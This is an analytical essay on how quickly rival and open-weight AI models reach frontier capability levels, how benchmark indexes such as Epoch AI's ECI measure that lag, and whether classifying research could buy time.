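# How quickly rival labs reproduce frontier AI capabilities, and whether classification could buy time

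## What is the lag, and why does classification depend on it?

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with software that uses them to turn a request into an answer. Developers find these numbers by training, in which thousands of specialised chips process text and other data and adjust the numbers a little at a time until the output improves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a typical process. The model was first trained on web text, other datasets and text generated by other models, then trained further to behave as an assistant. This takes a great deal of compute, meaning the computing power a developer has for experiments, training and running its models.

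The frontier is the highest level of capability any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier lab is a company working at or close to it. The best-known American frontier labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Chinese companies closest behind are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. Testers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some resemble an exam, while others give the model a job, such as repairing software or breaking into a simulated company network.

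A lab releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, and it can do so in two ways. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's machines and customers send requests to its service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model, but it permanently loses those options once the weights are public, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

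The lag is the time between one lab reaching a capability and a named rival, or group of rivals, reaching a comparable one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that the best closed model had reached 93 days earlier. This is the backward-looking gap, which measures how long ago the frontier was where the rival is today. The forward-looking gap is how long Moonshot will need to reach today's frontier, and any figure for it is a forecast.

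### Which rival, which capability, which starting date

The 93 days depend on three choices, and changing any one of them can double the answer or make it vanish.

The lag depends first on who the rival is. Between the leading American labs it can be only weeks. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the research group Epoch AI dates OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 to 23 April, sixteen days later. AISI counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. Open-weight rivals take longer, and Raschka's figure rises from 93 days to 177 if the rival has to be an American open-weight model. Chinese models, open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale fitted to results on many benchmarks. The relevant lag is therefore different for someone worried about a foreign government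 than for someone worried about criminals who download open-weight models.

Which capability is measured matters at least as much. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July 2026, it took first place on a ranking of models by the quality of their web pages, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to the same article in The Decoder, it scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level mathematics, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) observed in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that it was still behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath. So Kimi K3 was ahead of the frontier or more than seven months behind it, depending on the task.

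The lag varies even within one field. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on hacking. On short, separate tasks, it did about as well as closed models four months older. On a long simulated attack that requires planning and carrying out a chain of 32 steps, it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

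When people measure the lag, the choice they most often make without noticing is the starting date. A lab's internal lead is the time it has a capability before anyone outside hears of it. This usually lasts weeks or months, according to Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, but it has been longer. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck and Anders recall that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They think competition has since pushed labs to release faster. But labs may also have a reason to delay release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out that a model able to do the work of engineers and researchers may be worth more to a lab in-house than on sale to its competitors.

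The lag for Mythos Preview's level of capability could be put at under six months or more than nine, depending on the starting date. Anthropic gave its staff a first early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April, but kept it from general sale. The public got its first model of that class, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). On 1 December Amazon published the weights of a model, Ergo, whose score matched Fable 5's. That was 175 days after the release of Fable 5. But Mythos Preview was probably about as capable as Fable 5 (scaling01 estimates 161 for it on the ECI, against 160), and the lag was 238 days from its announcement and 280 from its first internal use.

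The last figure is the least reliable, since the February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic later tested. Comparing one lab's internal date with another's release date also exaggerates the lag, because Amazon presumably had Ergo running in-house before 1 December. A fair comparison uses the same kind of date for both labs, usually the release date, because labs rarely disclose internal dates.

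### Matching a method, a score, or real usefulness

"Comparable" hides another difficulty, because a rival can catch up in more than one sense.

A rival lab can reproduce the method, so that its own researchers know how to build the capability, but this takes longer than it sounds. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers a rival that understands a closed model's innovations on the day of release. The rival would still have to start a new training run, which might last three months, while the leader continued to advance. It would also need enough chips, and several of the companies trying to catch up have around a tenth of the leaders' compute.

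A rival can also match the leader's score without learning the leader's method, usually through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model picks up much of what the stronger one can do. Buck and Anders point out in a footnote that open-weight developers have probably distilled a lot, so the gap in capability understates how far behind they are in algorithms.

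A model that matches another's benchmark score may not be as useful. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. The likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, towards questions they can see. Interconnects finds that in practical use, open-weight models are less robust in long sessions despite their surprisingly strong scores, so users have to start afresh more often.

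The size of the lag depends partly on how reliable a capability needs to be. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart, gave Kimi K3 ten attempts at the 32-step network attack. The model completed the attack once, while the best publicly released closed models completed it six and seven times out of ten. Kimi K3 had nearly caught up for an attacker who can keep trying, but clearly not for someone who needs to succeed on the first attempt.

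### Classifying, securing and withholding

A government or a lab that wants to lengthen the lag has several tools, and people tend to run them together.

Classification is a government's legal restriction of information to people it has cleared to have it. Applied to AI research, it would cover knowledge: the training recipe, the results of experiments, perhaps the bare fact that some approach works. An uncleared researcher could not lawfully receive it, and a cleared one could not publish it or take it to a new employer. (Which research a government may lawfully treat this way is a question of its own.)

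Securing model files means keeping thieves away from the weights. A company can do this itself, with locked-down computers and staff checks, without relying on a secrecy law. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) distinguishes the theft of weights from the theft of algorithmic secrets. A thief who steals algorithmic secrets still has to train a model, but one who steals the weights needs only the hardware to run them, so the lag is close to zero however well the lab guards its methods.

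Withholding a model from sale restricts its use. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive security work, so competitors could not put questions to the model and train on its answers. But Anthropic also published a system card of more than 200 pages, from which every competitor could learn, with no security clearance, that a model could now find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help.

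Each of these leaves open routes that the others close. A lab could work under full classification and still sell access to the finished model, which rivals could then distil. A lab could also withhold its model, but a departing engineer could still take its methods elsewhere.

### What secrecy can buy

Suppose a leading lab reaches some capability in month 0, and as things stand its rival gets there in month 4. Now suppose the government had classified the research and the rival had got there in month 6. It is tempting to credit secrecy with six months. It bought two, because the rival would have needed four anyway:

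time bought = rival's arrival date under secrecy − rival's arrival date without it

Independent discovery also limits how much time secrecy can gain. A rival with good researchers and enough chips may reach the result without drawing on the leader's work. If that would take until month 7, even perfect secrecy would delay the rival by only three months.

We can roughly observe the 4 but not the 7, because today's rivals read papers, hire each other's staff and query each other's models, so nobody sees how fast they would progress on their own. There are therefore two ways to interpret a short lag.

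On one reading, there is little to protect, because rivals were already working on the same ideas and arrive soon after the leader, and the 7 is really about 5. Buck and Anders lean toward this reading. They doubt that the labs have much "secret sauce" and point out that open-weight models are not far behind despite less compute and worse data. Buck, a well-connected outside researcher, guesses that access to everything a lab employee knows would be worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. But Buck was estimating what would help a safety researcher, which differs from what would help a competitor's engineers, and the figure is small partly because Buck already hears a good deal of gossip.

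On the other reading, the lag is short because so much information gets out. Epoch AI lists several routes by which a lab's innovations reach others, including conversations between researchers, moves from one employer to another, and reconstruction from public information. It also lists distillation, which it guesses could reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold. If these routes explain the short lag, closing them might lengthen it from 7 months to 15.

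A figure like 93 days is equally consistent with both readings, and a more exact figure would not help distinguish them. Evidence about cases in which the leader hid its method could, as could evidence about how much each route contributes to catching up. The routes matter because classification would not block all of them. It could limit talk between researchers, job moves and papers, but it would not stop distillation, in which a customer pays for access to a model and trains on its answers. If distillation accounts for most of the catching up, the rival could still catch up in month 4 even with the research fully classified.

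## How is the lag measured?

Nearly every published figure for the lag comes from the same procedure. An analyst gives each model a score on a common scale, traces the best score to date for the leader and for the follower, and reads off how far apart in time the two lines are at the same height. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, does this about as simply as possible, with scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into one number. Of 324 open-weight models, 23 beat every open-weight model before them, and those 23 form the follower's line. If one of them came out on date D with a score of S, and T is the first date on which any closed model scored S or more, then

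gap = D − T

In June 2026 the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that score 3.4 months earlier. Anthropic's Fable 5 had already scored 60, but that doesn't affect the 3.4-month gap, which is backward-looking and measures only how much earlier GPT-5.4 reached 51.

The lag also depends on the day it is measured. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the first closed model with that score was 64 days old, by Raschka's count. The 93 days quoted earlier is the same gap measured 29 days later, on 3 December. The gap grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, and then it drops. Measuring only on the follower's release days records the gap at its low points, so it gives a shorter lag than averaging over all days, even for the same models.

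### One scale for models that sat different tests

The hard part is the score. Early models get almost nothing right on today's benchmarks, today's models get almost everything right on the early ones, and testers have never run every model on every benchmark. Artificial Analysis chooses a set of benchmarks and weights them by hand. Epoch AI borrowed a method from educational testing, where examiners have long had to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which comes from what statisticians call item response theory:

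expected score of model m on benchmark b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units. When the two are equal, the exponent is zero and the model should score 50 percent. A more capable model should score higher, and a less capable one lower.

The slope, α_b, sets how sharply the score responds to capability. Two of the benchmarks, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles), have the same difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. At 150, it should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML, but only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore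 better at distinguishing two models near 145, but it is close to useless for two models at 120 and 125, because both would score under 2 percent.

Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit the observed scores. It reports a central value and a range for each model. The fit uses only benchmark scores, so being recent or expensive doesn't raise a model's estimate. A model must have at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be included.

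The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scales all other scores accordingly. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still holds, a model 8 points behind the frontier can handle tasks about a third as long as a frontier model can.

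### Kimi K3, worked through

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published results on 35 benchmarks. In Moonshot's own results, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and OpenAI's week-old GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 were vision tests or agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps, and that none covered hacking, biology, very long documents or serious mathematics. On the Artificial Analysis index, which leans towards agentic and short coding tasks, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

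The ECI gave a different lag. Using the first results from Epoch AI and Moonshot, scaling01 computed a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3. That score falls between two OpenAI models on the American frontier line, GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March). K3 came out 161 days after the weaker model and 133 days after the stronger one, so the backward-looking gap was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. K3 scored almost the same as GPT-5.3 Codex, and linear interpolation between the two models gives a gap of 5.27 months.

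That range is less precise than it looks. K3 beat GPT-5.3 Codex by less than a tenth of a point. If it had scored just below, the comparison would have been with GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, and the same method would have given 5.3 to 7.1 months. The range also accounts only for the spacing of OpenAI's releases and leaves out the uncertainty in K3's score. The 90 percent interval for that score ran from 153.9 to 158.2, which is nearly four months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. scaling01 also fitted straight trend lines to the American and Chinese frontier models, which smooths out the jumps between releases, and got a lag of 6.1 months.

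The forward-looking gap needs a target and a forecast. The target was Claude Mythos Preview, which had no ECI, but Anthropic had published a score on its own version of the index. scaling01 converted this to 161, with a range of 158 to 166, and extended the trend lines until they reached it:

| Trend extended | Forecast date for a score of 161 | Time after Mythos Preview's announcement |
|---|---|---|
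| Moonshot's models | 23 December 2026 | 8.6 months |
| Z.ai's models | 31 December 2026 | 8.8 months |
| All Chinese frontier models | 7 March 2027 | 11 months |

These figures count from 7 April, when Anthropic announced the model. K3 appeared 100 days later, when five to eight months of the wait remained.

There is a simple reason why a forward-looking gap can exceed a backward-looking one. Looking back, the question is how long the leader took to cover the distance between the two. Looking forward, it is how long the follower will take. For a distance of G points,

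backward-looking gap = G / leader's speed

forward-looking gap = G / follower's speed

and the two agree only if both labs move at the same pace. By scaling01's estimate Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year with Mythos Preview counted, and Moonshot 13.8.

Moonshot seems to have beaten the forecast. The company unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*) and released the weights on 4 November. Raschka puts K3.1 Pro at 337 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a version of Artificial Analysis's scale suited to comparisons over time. No closed model before Fable 5.1 had scored that high, so K3.1 Pro was past Fable 5, which is about as capable as Mythos Preview. That would make the lag 6.5 months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the launch of K3.1 Pro. The launch came two months before the central forecast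 for Moonshot and two weeks before the start of the forecast's 90 percent range.

The forecast, however, uses the ECI rather than the Progress Index. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out, compared with about five months on the ECI, so the Progress Index may understate K3.1 Pro's lag as well. In Epoch AI's ECI data from 1 September, K3 was the best Chinese model at 157.3, and Fable 5 was at 162.5. To match Fable 5 by 23 October, Moonshot would have had to gain about 5 points in 99 days, a rate of 19 a year. That is faster than its trend but quite possible, so the forecast may prove less pessimistic on the ECI than it looks on the Progress Index.

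### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of 8 points and four months behind the frontier for January to May 2026. These figures seem inconsistent, because the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, it redraws the benchmark results at random many times and refits the whole index each time. An open-weight model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these refits. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average gap rose from four months to six.

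On 28 May, the last day of the period, for example, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 151.6 and the frontier was GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, a gap of just under 8 points. K2.6 scored higher than GPT-5 but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025. If the lag is counted from that date, open-weight models were 6.3 months behind.

The 5 percent rule may also count K2.6 as matching models that outscored it. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 2.6 points higher, but the two models' 90 percent intervals largely overlap (148 to 159 for K2.6, 150 to 163 for GPT-5.2 Pro). If that counts as a tie, the lag is measured from 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex became the frontier model, and shrinks to 3.7 months.

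That leaves a little under a month of difference between the six-month and seven-month figures, some of which is rounding. The rest is probably because the method treats the frontier as flat until a better model is released. K2.6 scored 151.6, about halfway between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the method counts its lag only from Gemini 3 Pro's release. A smooth line through the same models would have reached 151.6 earlier, making the gap longer.

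Under the 5 percent rule, the less precisely testers measure two models, the harder it is to show that one is better, and the shorter the reported lag. Four months is a fair estimate of how long the closed frontier has been demonstrably ahead, but six or seven months is a better guess at the actual lag over that period. Comparing Epoch AI's four months with Raschka's 93 days also calls for caution, because these similar figures come from different rules and different indexes.

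### Which way the errors run

Estimates of the lag differ most between public and private benchmarks. The analysis of 17 benchmarks mentioned earlier measures the lag on each benchmark separately instead of using a common index. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 crossed in January 2025, and each pair of crossings counted as a lag of about 4.3 months. Across about 110 such pairs, the lag differed by about four months between the nine public benchmarks and the eight private ones.

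If tuning to public questions explains the split, the private figure is more accurate, and public benchmarks show only about half the real lag. Epoch AI acknowledges in its FAQ that its index can overestimate models whose developers optimise for benchmarks, and it lists weaker results on private tests as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

But private benchmarks are biased in the opposite direction. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to keep the data. A faulty set-up at one of these companies can make a model perform slightly worse without anyone noticing. Some private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and questions from the ARC tests have passed through the closed labs' own services. Both problems would favor closed models and lengthen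 the measured lag. But it would take a lot of bad hosting and leaked questions to explain the whole four-month difference between the two groups, so the private figure is probably more accurate than the public one.

A subtler problem is that Epoch AI refits all scores jointly, so a new result for one model can shift the others. Between July and September, K3's score rose from 155.5 to 157.3. It stayed between the same two OpenAI models but moved closer to the midpoint, so the interpolated gap fell from 5.3 months to 4.9.

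The gap in points changed far more than the gap in time between Epoch AI's spring and September data. GPT-5.5 Pro's lead over Kimi K2.6 grew from just under 8 points to nearly 11. The gap in time on 28 May, by the rule that the higher score decides, is 6.3 months in both datasets, because K2.6 still falls between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A gap in time depends mainly on the order of the models, and refitting disturbs the order less than the distances, which is a good reason to trust the months over the points.

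The scores of the newest and best models are also the least reliable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, warns that the fit probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them yet, so most of the data come from the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in capability hardly changes the score.

Scores from different versions of an index can't be compared directly when the tests have changed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives K3 a score of 57, while Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives K3's stronger successor 55 on a later version of the index with different tests. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that Moonshot's newer model was weaker.

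Stepwise releases make any single reading of the lag unreliable, though they do not push it in a fixed direction. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported an ECI gap of five points on 1 September and noted that the gap resets with every release cycle. Five is below Epoch AI's average of eight, but it is weak evidence of a trend towards parity because K3 was still new and Fable 5 was nearly three months old. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the day of that reading.

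A study can only average the catch-ups that have happened, so it leaves out capabilities that no rival has matched by the time it closes, including the slow catch-ups still under way. In the September data, no Chinese model had reached the level of GPT-5.4 Pro. That lag, counted from 5 March, stood at 180 days, already longer than the 161 days K3 took to match GPT-5.3 Codex. The 17-benchmark analysis dates each lag by the follower's release instead of the leader's, so that unfinished catch-ups do not make recent lags look artificially short. This makes one year comparable with another, but it does not show how long the unfinished catch-ups will take.

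A general index also averages across fields, including some where rivals are further behind. Epoch AI fits a separate version to hacking benchmarks. On that version, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For concerns about hacking, that figure is a better measure than the general one.

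### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these methods measure the lag from when the public can first see a model. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, so Mythos Preview does not appear on its frontier line. This omission did not affect K3's backward-looking gap in July, because K3 was well below Mythos Preview's level. A missing model starts to affect the gap when a rival gets close to its level, as K3.1 Pro did in the autumn.

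If K3.1 Pro did match Mythos Preview, the lag could be any of the following, in months:

| Clock starts | To the launch of K3.1 Pro (23 October) | To the release of its weights (4 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff get an early Mythos Preview (24 February) | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview (7 April) | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| The public gets Fable 5 (9 June) | 4.5 | 4.9 |

As with Amazon's Ergo, the top row is too long, because it mixes an internal date with a public one. The correction is

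lag between internal dates = lag between public dates + leader's internal lead − follower's internal lead

Anthropic had some version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before announcing it. If Moonshot had K3.1 Pro for, say, 14 days before launch, the internal lag would be about 7.5 months, 28 days longer than the lag between the two announcements. If both labs held their models back for equally long, the two lags would be equal.

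A lag measured from public releases can mislead when a lab changes how long it keeps its models in-house. Suppose the leader starts holding its models for three months instead of one. Its rivals will then appear two months closer, though none of them has sped up. In July, scaling01 suspected that something like this explained K3's apparent success, arguing that American labs were holding back their strongest models because the legal position on models with dangerous hacking and weapons-related abilities was unclear, and that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had presumably finished training.

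Fable 5.1 came out about six weeks later, and Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after that. If the guess was right, Anthropic had its model at least 110 days before those weights came out. The lag between the labs would be that figure minus the time Moonshot had its own model before releasing it. If a government classified a lab's research and kept the resulting models off the market, this error would be even larger, because outsiders could no longer see when the lag began.

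## How far behind have rivals been, from GPT-3 to late 2026?

Rivals took about a year to publicly match GPT-3 and GPT-4. Most lags measured since 2024 fall between two and ten months. Within that range, the measured lag often depends more on the test than on the year.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. In a 2022 study for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier traced the models that followed. The South Korean company Naver announced a model of similar size, HyperCLOVA, a year after GPT-3, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs followed with Jurassic-1 in August 2021. DeepMind had finished training a stronger model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper, but did not publish it for another year. Researchers could not get the weights of a model this size until May 2022, when Meta offered them OPT-175B on request. GPT-3's lead therefore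 lasted seven months, a year or two years, depending on whether catching up means training a comparable model, announcing one or sharing its weights.

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and scores about 126 on the ECI. By Epoch AI's scores from October 2025, Anthropic reached that level with Claude 3 Opus in early March 2024, almost twelve months later. Google matched GPT-4 with the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model it had first shown that February. According to Epoch AI, a Chinese model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024, after 14 months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached GPT-4's level in July, after 16 months.

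These dates are less certain than they look. GPT-4's score has an error range of about 12 points, and OpenAI's June 2023 update of the model scores four points lower than the original. Some rivals might have caught up sooner if measured against the update.

### Chinese and open-weight models on general tests

Epoch AI measured how far Chinese models lagged behind the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025, counting models within one ECI point of each other as level. The lag averaged seven months and was never less than four. The longest was the 14 months Chinese models took to pass GPT-4.

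Rivals caught up with later American models faster. On the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 beat OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, after 9.4 months, and Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5 after 8.4 months. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.3 Codex after only 5.3 months, but the lag may have stopped shrinking, since GPT-5.4 Pro had already gone unmatched for longer than that by September.

Epoch AI's average lags for open-weight models are shorter, but they have grown slightly. The average was three months, or about 7 ECI points, for January 2023 to October 2025, and four months, or 8 points, for early 2026.

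Over almost the same years, the average lag was seven months for Chinese models and three for open-weight models, even though Epoch AI describes the two gaps as closely similar because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The gaps are similar today, but in 2024 Meta was still a leading open-weight developer. Its Llama 3.1 405B scored 128.1 in July of that year, within half a point of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was 71 days old. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released six weeks before Llama, scored 125.5, about level with the original GPT-4. Meta's models therefore shortened the open-weight lag without affecting the Chinese one. The difference between the two lags disappeared when Chinese labs took over the open-weight lead around the end of 2024. Some of the slight growth in the open-weight lag may reflect Meta's departure rather than slower progress by the remaining developers.

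### DeepSeek V4: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released the weights of V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran it on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. By DeepSeek's own results, it was level with models only two months old. Other testers landed in between:

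| Comparison | V4 Pro was about level with | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own results | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, 32-step network attack | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| CAISI, nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 |

CAISI's individual scores explain most of the disagreement. V4 Pro got 96 or 97 percent on three sets of contest mathematics problems and beat Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model from February, on all three. But OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini also got at least 90 percent, so these tests are too easy to separate a good model from a much better one.

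V4 Pro fell well behind Opus 4.6 on harder or less familiar tests. It scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. It scored 46 percent to Opus 4.6's 63 on ARC-AGI-2's puzzles, and an estimated 32 percent to Opus 4.6's 46 on hacking challenges. DeepSeek had not reported results on any of the three.

CAISI combines the results on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5, which came out one day earlier, has 1,260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by

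10^(460/400) ≈ 14

so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks on which V4 Pro has an even chance.

A poor set-up probably does not explain V4 Pro's weak results, because CAISI ran the model itself on rented chips and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a test of graduate-level science. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance. Eight months is therefore a better estimate than two of how far V4 Pro lags in general ability, although a customer who mainly wants contest mathematics solved would not notice the difference.

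CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gave a shorter lag. Z.ai released that model on 16 June, and CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. I would not count on the apparent two-month gain on the frontier since April, because CAISI left abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects, out of the second comparison. On most of the tests given to both models, GLM-5.2 scored only a point or two higher than V4 Pro, and on PortBench it scored slightly lower.

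### Hacking

AISI's measurements suggest that open-weight models have been catching up with the frontier at hacking. Those released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on its tests, and by July 2026 the gap was 4 to 7 months. For the shorter tasks, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 problems, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require ten years of security experience. GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on these tasks, and the lag held at every level of difficulty.

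The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched in AISI's testing date from February 2026, before the large jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps as quickly. The gap of 6 to 7 months on Epoch AI's hacking index in October is a single measurement from different tests, so it does not show that the gap has widened again since July.

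Kimi K3 was the first prominent test of how open-weight models compare with the frontier after April. UK AISI and CAISI asked it to build attacks exploiting 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models reached the most serious outcome, running any code they chose on the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 reached it for none. In the simulated network attack, K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

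The two institutes did not convert this distance into months, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 allows a rough estimate. On the same 41 flaws, CAISI had scored GPT-5.5 at 40.7 percent and Mythos Preview at 57.2 percent. If the runs are comparable, K3 still trailed GPT-5.5, which was 84 days old when K3 launched, so K3 was more than 84 days behind. Mythos Preview, announced in April, had the best of the earlier scores, and by late July the leading models averaged 76 percent. At that pace, a 44-point deficit could build up in well under a year.

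The institutes also called the comparison preliminary, and K3's overall hacking score is based on this one benchmark alone. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards, so the results show more capability than an ordinary customer can get from those models.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the December figures

K3.1 Pro came closer to the frontier, at least on general tests. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its launch on 23 October. Willison (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026) noted that only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Artificial Analysis expected the release of K3.1 Pro's weights to narrow the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from 12 points to 3.

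The gap widened again after Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models in November. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. In about six weeks, the gap had shrunk by three quarters and then returned almost to its original size.

Raschka compares several major open-weight releases on the Progress Index, each on the day its weights came out:

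| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | United States | 175 |

The Chinese lag shortens over this sequence, while the American open-weight lag more than doubles. Five selected releases are weak evidence for a trend, but they show that American open-weight developers do not necessarily stay close to the American frontier.

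### Between the American labs

The leading American labs follow each other much more closely. Epoch AI's scores from May 2026 make it possible to work out how long each new frontier model stood before a different American lab matched or beat it:

| Frontier model | First match by another American lab | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 7 August 2025) | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google, 18 November 2025) | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
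| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI, 11 December 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI, 5 February 2026) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google, 19 February 2026) | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 14 |

The lead changed four times between 18 November and 5 March. The error ranges are wider than most of the score differences, so any single row could be wrong, but lags of weeks were typical throughout the period.

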